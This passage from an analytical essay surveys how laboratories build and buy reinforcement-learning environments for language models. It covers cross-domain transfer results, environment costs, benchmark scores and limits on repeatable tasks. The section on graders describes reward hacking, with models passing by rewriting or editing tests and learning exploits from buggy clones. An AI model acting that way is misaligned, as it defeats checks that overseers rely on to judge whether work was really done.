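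Training in one domain can also reduce performance in another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model first on mathematics and then on science, it scored 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. In the reverse order it scored 77.8% and 25.4%, so the later mathematics training left the science score 13 points below that from science training alone. The worst order of three domains (science, then mathematics, then logic) left logic at 63.8%, compared with 88.1% after logic training alone. Training on a mixture of the three gave 95.4% in logic, 40.0% in science and 80.4% in mathematics, close to or above the scores from training on each domain separately. This interference is therefore a stronger reason to mix domains than to avoid training on many of them.

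### From games to mathematics

Puzzles and games are useful for studying transfer because they contain little of the subject matter that mathematics tests cover. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that a base model trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying, scored 68.4% on MATH500. A version of the model that its developers had trained to follow instructions scored about the same, at 69.0%. Training on the puzzles had an inconsistent effect on programming.

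In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on games improved little at the games themselves but gained 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a group of tasks labelled cognition. The paper suggests that the games taught the models to satisfy several constraints at once. But the models also received a reward for answering in the right format, and their scores jumped early in training as they learned the format. Better formatting could therefore explain part of the gain in algebra.

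*SPIRAL* (2025) has models play simple two-player games against themselves, then looks for the same reasoning patterns in their solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which makes sense because fewer mathematics problems call for it. Working through cases is common in mathematics anyway, so its frequency there doesn't show whether the models learned it from the games.

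More games seem to work better than one. In *Stratagem* (2026), training on several games gave better results than training on any single game on six of nine benchmarks. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of variety more carefully in *GameSmith* (2026). They used a language model to write 26 new games, added the three from *SPIRAL*, and had a larger model play them against itself. They then trained smaller models to imitate its reasoning and moves. With the number of recorded games held fixed, going from 4 kinds of game to 23 raised Qwen3-4B's average on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 59.1 to 63.5. Each figure is an average over three random selections of games. With all 29 kinds, about 1,000 recorded games gave nearly the full benefit.

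Imitation training on the full collection of games raised Qwen3-4B's average mathematics score from 32.5 to 45.7. Training on only the original three games raised it to 39.6, and training on a set of ordinary reasoning problems raised it to 40.6, even though 43% of that set was competition mathematics. A model trained on the same games with the reasoning removed scored only 10.7, so formatting can't explain the gain. Much of the benefit must come from copying the larger model's way of reasoning, regardless of subject.

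Li and colleagues point out that many of the new games score hands or inventories by arithmetic, so the recordings contain calculations that the original three games don't require. Their advantage over the original games is therefore closer to coverage of arithmetic in the training data than to transfer from strategy. The effect also depends on the model. Mistral-Nemo, an older model from another company, improved only from 16.1 to 17.2 in mathematics, and the ordinary problems helped it more.

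Reinforcement learning contributed a small part of the total gain in *GameSmith*. Imitation raised the average score across 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised it to 64.9 with the paper's new training method, or to 62.7 with *SPIRAL*'s method.

### From short tasks to long ones

The tasks in these studies take a model minutes, while many jobs take a person weeks. Longer tasks can be harder even if every skill transfers perfectly. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, completes 61% of 50-step tasks but fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks. So a low score on long tasks doesn't by itself show that training on short ones failed to transfer. The model may need to make fewer errors per step, or to practice noticing and fixing them.

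The available measurements cover only a small range of task lengths. Xi and colleagues' hard tasks tend to require more exploration than their easy ones. In TextCraft, training the 7-billion-parameter model on easy tasks brought it to 98.2% on easy tasks and raised its score on hard ones from 16.0% to 47.4%. Training on hard tasks raised the hard-task score to 57.3%. The gap between the two hard-task results may come partly from length and partly from other kinds of difficulty.

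Liu and colleagues found that the average length of an attempt ranged from 34 steps in WebShop to 44 in Sokoban. Training in WebShop hurt performance in SciWorld, where attempts averaged 43.5 steps, no more than training in the two environments with longer attempts did. But every failed attempt was counted as 50 steps, so these averages reflect a task's difficulty as well as its length.

In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive why models get worse on very long inputs. Amodei replied that a laboratory may train a model on short inputs and then serve it to customers with long ones, and that "maybe you get these degradations". In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel infers that reinforcement learning on short tasks doesn't necessarily produce good performance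 on long ones. If training doesn't transfer from short tasks to long ones, he argues, transfer from office tasks to building a business must be even harder. He adds that he may be reading too much into the remark.

Amodei was probably talking only about how much text a model can process at once. Just before this, he had called long inputs "an engineering and inference problem" and described how hard it is to store so much information in a chip's memory. The amount of text a model can process at once is different from how long it can pursue a goal. A model can read a very long document to answer one question, or work for days with a short input if its harness saves notes and removes old material.

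Even on this reading, the remark gives the critics some support, because Amodei's solution is to train at longer lengths, which extends coverage rather than relying on transfer. But the remark provides little evidence about whether planning and error correction carry over from short tasks to long ones. Testing that would require training on tasks up to a certain length and measuring success on longer tasks made of the same steps.

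### From work with a grader to work without one

In the same interview, Amodei says that Anthropic already sees substantial generalization from tasks with checkable results to tasks without them. He gives no data, and he says he is least certain about this kind of generalization, citing tasks such as planning a Mars mission and writing a novel.

Yin and colleagues tested a modest version of this step. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, varying the prompts and the reward separately. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences that scores any reply without seeing a correct answer. They measured the quality of open-ended replies with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a judging model compares each reply with one from a reference model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model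 won, along with its accuracy on MATH500.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer checking | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Several subjects | Answer checking | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Several subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

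Training on mathematics transferred considerably to conversation, where no program can check the replies. It produced 45% of the AlpacaEval gain from direct training on conversation, and 71% of the Arena-Hard gain. The untrained model had never learned to hold a conversation, though, so part of the gain may come from learning to give a complete and orderly answer to any prompt.

Training on checkable questions from several subjects, rather than mathematics alone, added five points on AlpacaEval and two on Arena-Hard. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size trained with answer checking on 46 times as many prompts, did no better, scoring 30.3 and 65.0. Keeping the several subjects but replacing the answer check with the reward model added 13 and 8 points. On these benchmarks, changing what the grader rewards mattered more than adding subjects. A large collection of environments that all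 check a final result may have the same limitation.

In the other direction, the model trained on conversation gained almost as much in mathematics as the one trained on mathematics, even though its training never checked whether answers were correct. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning. If so, laboratories could train directly on much of the work that lacks an automatic grader and rely less on transfer. But a reward model and a judging model may share preferences, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a reply is good. The approach also offers little help with a Mars mission, since a plan can score well with every judge and still fail.

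### New abilities or more reliable ones

Transfer also depends on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. The usual way to investigate this is a measure called pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Training can make a model more useful while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate on the first to 90% but lowers it on the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, the untrained model solves both almost every time, while the trained model solves only the first.

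Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning had mostly made the models they tested more likely to find solutions already within the base model's reach. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed many. The researchers who trained ProRL, the small reasoning model that RLVE later improved, replied that such experiments had stopped too early and covered too few kinds of task. They trained for much longer on more varied problems and reported gains even with many attempts, including on some tasks where the base model never succeeded.

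More recently, Yin and colleagues tested three of their trained models on 90 problems from the AIME competitions. All three beat the untrained model at every number of attempts up to 32. This is evidence against the untrained model overtaking trained ones within a few dozen attempts, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because Yue and colleagues' argument concerns larger numbers of attempts, often in the hundreds.

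Since GRPO learns only from groups of attempts with mixed results, a new ability has to develop from attempts that occasionally succeed. Liu and colleagues faced this limit in SciWorld, where extensive reinforcement learning left the success rate near zero until they supplied expert demonstrations. Training on easier tasks can sometimes help. Xi and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model solved 2.3% of hard TextCraft tasks before training and 49.4% after training only on easy ones. Whether this was a new ability depends on whether the untrained model occasionally solved most of the hard tasks, or often solved a few and never solved the rest.

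If reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities a model already has, narrow training can produce broad gains. For example, training on logic puzzles could improve the model's use of mathematics it had already learned from text. These gains should come quickly, and Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the improvement in checkable domains. But adding more environments would bring diminishing returns once the model could use what it already knew. If reinforcement learning can also build new abilities, more varied environments could teach the model new skills to combine, and transfer could keep growing as environments are added.

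The distinction between learning new skills and making existing ones more reliable matters less for long tasks. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time completes about one attempt in 38,000, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes more than a third. Both models can complete the task given enough attempts, but only the second succeeds often enough to be useful. Reinforcement learning that only made existing skills more reliable could therefore let a model finish long tasks it had never practised, provided they consist of steps it already knows.

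## How environments are built, what they cost and which work they cannot reproduce

A laboratory can train only on environments that someone has built and given a grader. The six main ways to build them differ in where the grader comes from and what each makes more varied.

| Method | Source of the grader | What becomes more varied |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-written tasks | The expert's rubric or reference answer | Goals and professional knowledge |
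| Clones of applications | The final state of the clone's data | Screens, tools and rules |
| Tasks from code repositories | The project's own tests | Code, usually behind the same terminal |
| Procedural generation | A checker that comes with the generator | Instances of one kind of problem |
| Environments written by models | Code or a rubric from the same model | Potentially anything the model can describe and check |
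| Replication training | The behaviour of the original program | Kinds of software, with one kind of goal |

### Experts, clones and existing code

Laboratories hire doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals through firms such as Mercor and Surge. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), these contractors design tasks, write the expected solutions and specify the reward, often as a rubric listing what a good answer must contain. Other graders use reference answers. In Agents' Last Exam, a set of over 1,000 expert tasks described in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), programs and judging models compare the files an agent produces with hidden reference files.

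Expert knowledge is hard to collect in quantity, as XLANG Lab found when it built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks. Interviews with practitioners led to good tasks but were expensive to scale. Questionnaires were quick but yielded few usable tasks, because respondents misjudged how complex the tasks should be and rarely supplied missing details. About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and practice with the software. Even carefully made tasks therefore probably contain little of the knowledge that professionals never write down.

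Environment companies make clones by hiring developers to copy the interface of a site such as DoorDash, then sell the copy to laboratories. Others rebuild larger products such as Slack, Salesforce and Gmail. Builders can also combine clones. A coding task might include a code editor, a browser and a copy of Slack, where a colleague asks for a change halfway through the work. A clone brings new screens, tools and rules, so it counts as a new environment even under the strict definition. Some software doesn't need to be cloned, because the company HUD sells tools that run an existing program in a container and translate the model's commands into clicks and typing.

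Cloned websites work better as environments than live ones, because live sites change their layout, block automated visitors and keep histories that nobody can reset. For these reasons, XLANG Lab hosts its own copies of 31 web services.

Code repositories are the cheapest source of realistic tasks, since programmers have already written the solutions and tests. Kourabi and Patel describe the pipeline behind SWE-rebench, a collection of Python tasks. It starts with 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 30,000 projects and keeps those that programmers accepted, that describe a problem well and that add or change tests. A language model then writes installation instructions for each one, and the system runs the tests. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the real fix, all the failing tests pass after it, and the fix breaks nothing else. This leaves 21,336 tasks,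 or 4.7% of the pull requests.

Another project, SWE-smith, gets more tasks out of each repository by adding bugs to working code. A model may insert a subtle error or undo an old fix, or a program may delete a loop. The pipeline keeps a bug only if it breaks an existing test. Such methods produce tens of thousands of tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

### Generators, models and replication

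Procedural generation, the method behind RLVE and XLand, can produce an unlimited number of problems, but people have to write a new generator for each new kind of problem.

Language models can remove this limit by writing the generators, tools and graders themselves, as they did for the 26 new games in *GameSmith*. But a model may write the same misunderstanding into both a task and its grader, so that the two agree and are both wrong. XLANG Lab asked a language model to propose tasks for *OSWorld 2.0* and found three recurring problems: unrealistic input files, workflows that strung together unrelated operations, and designs that overlooked valid alternative solutions, which left openings for reward hacking. The lab ended up using models only for ideas. Better models may propose better tasks, and generated environments have already improved small models in experiments such as *EnvScaler*.

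Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who work at the environment-building company Mechanize, propose replication training in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. A model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves exactly the same way. They suggest starting with command-line tools that implement obscure hashing or encryption algorithms, then moving on to websites, professional software and games. The original program defines the correct behaviour, and the internet holds a huge supply of software to copy.

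This still requires good tests, which Barnett and colleagues acknowledge take substantial engineering effort to write. A copy can match the original program on every input the grader tries and still differ on others. For example, a copied hashing tool might handle ordinary text correctly but fail on an empty file. A popular open-source program may also be a poor target, because its code could have been in the model's pretraining data.

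Replication could give models practice at following long instructions, noticing earlier mistakes and keeping at a project that would take a person months. But the goal is always to match a specification, so the model never has to decide what is worth building. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubt that replication would be enough to automate all work, and expect that models trained this way could still be weak at management and at planning outside software.

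### From six years of tasks to ten thousand

Barnett and colleagues measure training material by how long a person would need to do the tasks. They put DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning at roughly 600,000 mathematics problems and assume five minutes for each:

$$600{,}000 \times 5\ \text{minutes} = 3{,}000{,}000\ \text{minutes} = 50{,}000\ \text{hours} \approx 5.7\ \text{years}.$$

These are years of continuous effort, day and night. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years.

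They also estimate that this stage used about $6\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, while the initial training of a frontier model takes about $6\times10^{26}$. A reinforcement-learning run on that scale would use 1,000 times as much compute. With the same number of attempts per task and passes through the data, it would also need 1,000 times as much task-time, or roughly 6,000 years. Barnett and colleagues consider 10,000 years the right order of magnitude and compare it to the human effort behind a project like Windows Server 2008.

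The estimate depends on its inputs. Twice as many attempts per task or half as many starting problems would halve the task-time. But the gap it describes is large. If each of DeepSeek's 24,667 coding tasks took a full eight-hour day, which is generous for a bug fix, they would total about 22.5 years.

At market prices, the cost of a training run depends heavily on the length of its tasks. A run with 50 million hours of task-time needs 600 million five-minute problems, which would cost $120 billion at $200 each. The same time in eight-hour tasks needs only 6.25 million, which would cost $1.25 billion at the same price. Longer tasks usually cost more to write, so the real saving would be smaller, but even at $2,000 each the total would be $12.5 billion. This helps to explain the appeal of replication training, which is meant to supply long tasks without paying an expert to invent each one.

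### Prices and spending

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, though in rare cases a task can cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a product as complex as Slack at about $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Many interviewees work for companies that sell environments, so they benefit if buyers see environments as essential, but a researcher on the buying side confirmed the $200 to $2,000 range for tasks.

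These prices make variety in environments much more expensive than variety in tasks. Another task in an existing Slack clone costs $200 to $2,000, while another application of the same quality costs 150 to 1,500 times as much before any tasks are added. A buyer who measures variety by the number of tasks will therefore tend to get many tasks in few environments. Simple websites are more affordable, at $20,000 each. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At that price, a few hundred would cost several million dollars.

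Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training. At that rate, a laboratory that buys a cheap task with a faulty grader wastes more on compute than it saves on the purchase.

Nobody has published a reliable total for spending on environments. The most recent figure for a single laboratory dates from September 2025, when The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Figures from 2026 cover wider categories:

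- Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from model developers. By June its annualized revenue was $2 billion, and it expected $2.8 billion by the end of the year. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays these numbers from The Information. They include expert feedback and evaluation as well as environments.
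- The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to Forbes. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out that no source separates environments from the rest.
- In China, a single record of a user's behaviour in an application sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a work process for around 10,000 yuan, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026).

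Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the experts it hires, so even a fast-growing vendor is largely selling people's time. The company is also moving further into environments. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported its purchase of an environment builder in July. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (PYMNTS, 2026).

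Compute costs far more than environments. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Spending $1 billion a year on environments would be about 6% of that annualized figure, although the compute bill also covers serving customers. A laboratory could afford several times as many environments if they were worth having.

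Industry revenue also overstates how many different environments exist, because vendors can sell the same one to several customers. ChinaTalk, an outlet that covers Chinese technology, reported in November 2026 that each additional sale of a finished product costs the vendor almost nothing. Environments also lose value as models improve, so vendors have a reason to sell them widely and soon.

### When the grader rewards the wrong thing

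Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. Suppose two of eight attempts at a repository bug pass, one by fixing the bug and the other by rewriting the test. The update rule gives both the same positive advantage. If rewriting the test succeeds more often than fixing the bug, it becomes more common in later groups. Once all eight attempts rewrite the test, they all receive the same reward, and the model can no longer learn the honest fix from that task.

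Adding environments doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning exploits. If a thousand repositories all let the model pass by editing the tests, training reinforces test editing as a general skill. Only environments where that exploit fails would weaken it.

Graders for long tasks have more places for such mistakes. In an example from *OSWorld 2.0*, the task asks for the shortest walking route, but a grader that checks only the waypoints would also accept a driving route. An agent could also earn credit improperly through files, browser storage or a project's metadata. To find these loopholes, XLANG Lab has a coding agent write tests for each task, two people complete it independently, and several frontier agents attempt it. The typical task takes a person about 1.6 hours, so the two human attempts take over three hours before anyone revises the grader. An interviewee who founded an environment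 company told Barber and Denain that such checking takes "many many iterations".

Graders also reject correct work, for example over a harmless difference in format. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after examining 138 of its problems and finding serious faults in 59.4% of them. The sample came from problems that models often failed, according to The Decoder's article "OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on", so the share in the full set is probably lower. If a grader rejects every correct solution during training, all attempts fail and the compute is wasted. A grader that rejects only some correct solutions does more harm, because it pushes the model away from good work and towards whatever style the grader accepts.

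A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many builders have an AI model quickly produce a buggy copy of a website, and that a lot of these environments are useless. If the checkout button in a copy sometimes does nothing, a model trained on it may learn to press the button five times, which could place five orders in a real shop.

Buyers have become more careful. Huxiu reports that Chinese laboratories now calculate their return on purchases, test the effect of leaving a vendor's data out of training, and blacklist vendors whose data is messy. Some Chinese laboratories reportedly buy the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI because those have already proved useful. This is sensible for each buyer, but it suggests that there are far fewer good environments than environments on sale.

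### Work that nobody can rerun

Better graders and more money would not help with every kind of work. In his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that a domain suits this kind of training only if its results are checkable and it is "grindable", meaning that a laboratory can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. A laboratory can give each of a thousand agents its own copy of a repository, but it can't have each of them run the same candidate's campaign in the same election.

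GRPO needs such repetition because it learns only by comparing attempts at the same task. PPO can learn from a single attempt, but the network that predicts how well the attempt should go must first be trained on many similar situations, and elections differ in many ways. Both methods therefore need a lot of experience, but the need to repeat the same task comes partly from the current use of GRPO.

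Patel's other examples are building a business, winning court cases and trading profitably. Results may take months or years, and nobody can go back, change one decision and see whether the outcome changes. He attributes the problem to how much experience models need. A learner that learned more from each attempt would not need thousands of identical ones.

Laboratory experiments are easier to repeat than elections but harder to repeat than software tasks. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, and many take days. At $500 each, 64 attempts would cost $32,000, while 64 attempts at a coding task cost very little. Companies such as Periodic Labs and Medra are building automated laboratories to produce experimental data. Their work suggests that repeatability is a matter of degree and that funding and automation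 can increase it.

### Computer use as a test of the argument

Patel's main evidence is that models were slow to learn to use ordinary software through the screen, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. He thinks this was because the tasks were hard to repeat. A laboratory can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Amazon does block most AI agents, as Barber and Denain note, and it has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool. Patel also mentions other possible causes, including a shortage of good visual data in initial training.

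Models now do well on short computer tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent at 90.2% in August. Tasks in that family of benchmarks take a person about two minutes, but the typical task in *OSWorld 2.0* is about 48 times longer. In one of them, the agent must file an expense claim, which involves finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing an order through email and a bank site, and reacting to a new message that changes the task.

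Two kinds of score describe the results, and they are easy to confuse. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the formulas, in which $s_i$ is the share of credit earned on task $i$ out of $N$ tasks:

$$\text{partial}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i,\qquad \text{full}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{s_i=1\}.$$

The full-completion score counts only tasks on which the agent earned all the credit. The average credit on unfinished tasks is (partial − full)/(100 − full), where "partial" and "full" are the partial-credit and full-completion scores. The table gives all three as percentages. The results come from *OSWorld 2.0*, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page as of November 2026, and a leaderboard kept by Steel.

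| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | 43 | The benchmark's authors, June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | 62.7 | 49 | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4 | 68.3 | 54 | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | 62 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3 | 77.7 | 60 | Snorkel AI |

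Snorkel AI sells training data and helped produce the benchmark. Its page lists Opus 5 twice at the same effort setting, with full-completion scores 13 points apart, and doesn't explain the difference. Steel also warns that the August release changed the tasks and the grading, so scores from June and November are not strictly comparable. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6%, which OpenAI published, is a partial score on the 82 tasks that don't need an internet connection, so it can't be compared with the full-completion figures.

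Even on the lower entry for Opus 5, the share of tasks fully completed rose by half in about five months. Unless easier tasks or grading explain most of that rise, progress on computer use is no longer slow. The best systems still leave more than half of the tasks unfinished, though, and an expense claim that earns 60% of the credit may be useless to the person who filed it.

This progress weakens Patel's example more than his argument. He predicted that computer use would improve quickly once laboratories had good clones, and they have been buying many. XLANG Lab needed clones just to measure the skill reliably. Rapid progress in a domain without any simulator would be evidence against his argument. But the laboratories haven't published how much of the improvement came from training in clones, so the results don't confirm his explanation.

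The errors that XLANG Lab observed in June fit his explanation less well. The agents were good at clicking and typing, which is what practice in clones should teach first. They failed because they forgot stated constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. An agent can practise avoiding all of these mistakes in a code repository or a text-based office, without a copy of Amazon. The shortage of clones may have held back the basic skills, but the remaining failures look more like general weaknesses on long tasks.

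### A world larger than any simulator

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed object more broadly that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator (their "big world hypothesis", as summarized in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). An agent's picture of the world is therefore always an approximation, which the agent has to keep correcting as it acts. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". They also have a commercial interest in this view, because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

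The claim about complexity is hard to dispute, but training in simulators may still work, because a simulator only has to reproduce what matters for the skill. For balancing accounts, that is a fairly small set of rules. A simulator of an election would have to reproduce how millions of people respond to events and how opponents respond to the campaign, and nobody knows how to reduce that to a few rules. The point about continual correction applies even to simple software, because a clone of Slack reproduces the version its builders copied, while the real product keeps changing.

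There are four main replies to these objections, and they rescue different amounts of the original plan.

Models could build the clones. Patel accepts this for computer use and adds that rebuilding a complex application is itself good practice for a model, an idea close to replication training. ChinaTalk suggests that a laboratory may soon prefer to have GPT-6 Astra make an environment for producing slides rather than buy one. Using models in this way could sharply reduce the $300,000 price of a complex clone. But a builder needs access to the original application to check the copy, and the owner can restrict that access. Kourabi and Patel report that Google has tightened limits on automated access to products such as Gmail. Clones can also reproduce only work done in software.

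A second possibility is a learned simulator, a network trained on records of real events to predict what happens after each action. A laboratory could rerun a situation as often as it liked. *OSWorld 2.0* already includes a small version of this, a simulated user that answers an agent's questions from a fixed set of facts. Someone could similarly build an electorate of simulated voters. But reinforcement learning reinforces whatever scores well, including behavior that exploits the simulator's mistakes. A campaign that wins over simulated voters might only be exploiting a flaw in the simulation, and checking this would require real elections. Periodic Labs plans a more cautious approach for materials science. Its system would test ideas in increasingly accurate simulators and then in physical experiments.

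Laboratories could also train on what happens when customers use their models. Patel prefers this solution because laboratories can see from deployment what people want done and which mistakes models make at work. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's compute goes to serving users, and that the model currently learns almost nothing from it. The prices Huxiu reports for records of user behaviour show that laboratories value such data, and the coding company Cursor already trains models on its own. But each customer's situation occurs once, often without a clear score, and many companies will not want a supplier to train on their confidential work. Training on deployment data would also replace part of the plan to scale environments rather than support it, because the model would learn new work by doing it.

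The last reply is that a model doesn't need to rehearse an election if it can learn during one. Varied environments would teach it to explore, notice errors and update its plans, and it would then use those abilities during the campaign. Patel explains the optimists' version by comparing the model to an employee who becomes useful after six months on the job. If a model could keep six months of experience in its input, it might learn the job without any change to its weights. He objects that the lessons would be lost unless they got back into the weights, where other copies could use them.

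In-context learning also needs feedback that arrives in time to be useful, but a candidate learns the result of an election only when the campaign is over. Polls, donations and attendance at events come earlier but are noisy and sometimes misleading, so a model trained only with reliable graders might trust them too much.

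## Whether building so many environments is a sign of poor generalization

Barnett and colleagues, who want far more environments, complain that reinforcement learning on narrow tasks produces brittle models that generalize poorly. Critics of building more environments would agree, but doubt that much more variety would fix the problem.

### The analogy with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Barnett and colleagues think language models went through something similar. Until OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers usually got the best results on a language task by training a model on general text and then on examples of that task. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and it often beat models trained specially for them. Barnett and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to change in the same way once laboratories train across thousands of varied environments.

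In February 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Patel a similar story about GPT-1 and GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a small collection of literary text, largely fan fiction as he remembers it. When researchers measured how well models of that period predicted other kinds of text, they found that improvement on the fiction didn't carry over well. GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and it generalized much better. Amodei recalls giving the model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression that nobody had set out to teach it.

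He thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same stages, starting with mathematics contests, then code, and now many other tasks. On this view, Anthropic builds environments for the same reason OpenAI collected web pages, which is to get enough variety for the model to generalize, rather than to cover every skill. The number of environments would then be no more a sign of weak generalization than the number of pages in GPT-2's training set.

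However, GPT-2's history doesn't show whether its gains came from transfer or from coverage. The web contains news, recipes and legal notices, so a model trained on it would predict all of these better even if nothing it learned from one helped with another. In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel raised this possibility with Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the laboratory Safe Superintelligence. Pretraining (the initial training on text) might include so much practice at almost everything that the model doesn't need to generalize much. The house-price example is better evidence of transfer, though the web has plenty of tables too. GPT-2 was also larger than GPT-1 and was trained on more text, so variety wasn't the only thing that changed.

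Supply is a bigger problem for the analogy. Barnett and colleagues estimate that people would take tens of thousands of years to write the 300 billion tokens of text used to train GPT-3. At three quarters of a word per token and 40 words a minute, typing it without a break would take about 10,700 years, close to the 10,000 years of task-time that they think reinforcement learning needs. But people had already written the text for their own reasons, and Barnett and colleagues concede that pretraining would have been impractical if developers had needed to write it. Their replication training would also use existing material, but only for one kind of goal.

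Nobody had to choose the text, either; Sutskever says the answer to what to train on was "everything". Text that people write for their own purposes covers a lot of what people do. An environment builder has to decide what to include, and work that is easy to grade, popular with customers or similar to a benchmark is likely to be overrepresented. A laboratory could therefore build a thousand environments and still have large gaps in the same places as its competitors.

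The analogy with pretraining is a good reason to expect more transfer from broad training than from narrow training. It's a much weaker reason to expect laboratories to achieve enough breadth, because they have to build environments for reinforcement learning, while pretraining could draw on the variety of text that already existed.

### What the scaling curves measure

GPT-3 was also part of a predictable trend, in which language models' errors in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as developers added compute. In his December 2025 essay *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel accuses optimists of using the prestige of that trend to support their case for reinforcement learning, which he says has no well-fitted public trend.

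There was one by then, although it answers a narrower question than the one Patel cares about. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate $R$ after an amount of compute $C$:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B=2$, for example, a model achieves 80% of its possible gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times, so further training adds little.

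Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Changes to the method could raise the ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held out at random from the training set. These problems test new tasks of a familiar kind, which is the least demanding form of transfer. The researchers added compute by going through the same training problems more times, and the formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. The experiment wasn't designed to test the optimists' prediction that adding different environments will raise the ceiling on unfamiliar tasks, and they explicitly leave the wider question of generalization open. Scores on the held-out problems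 and on outside benchmarks tended to rise together, but with small batches the benchmark scores stopped improving early while the held-out score kept rising.

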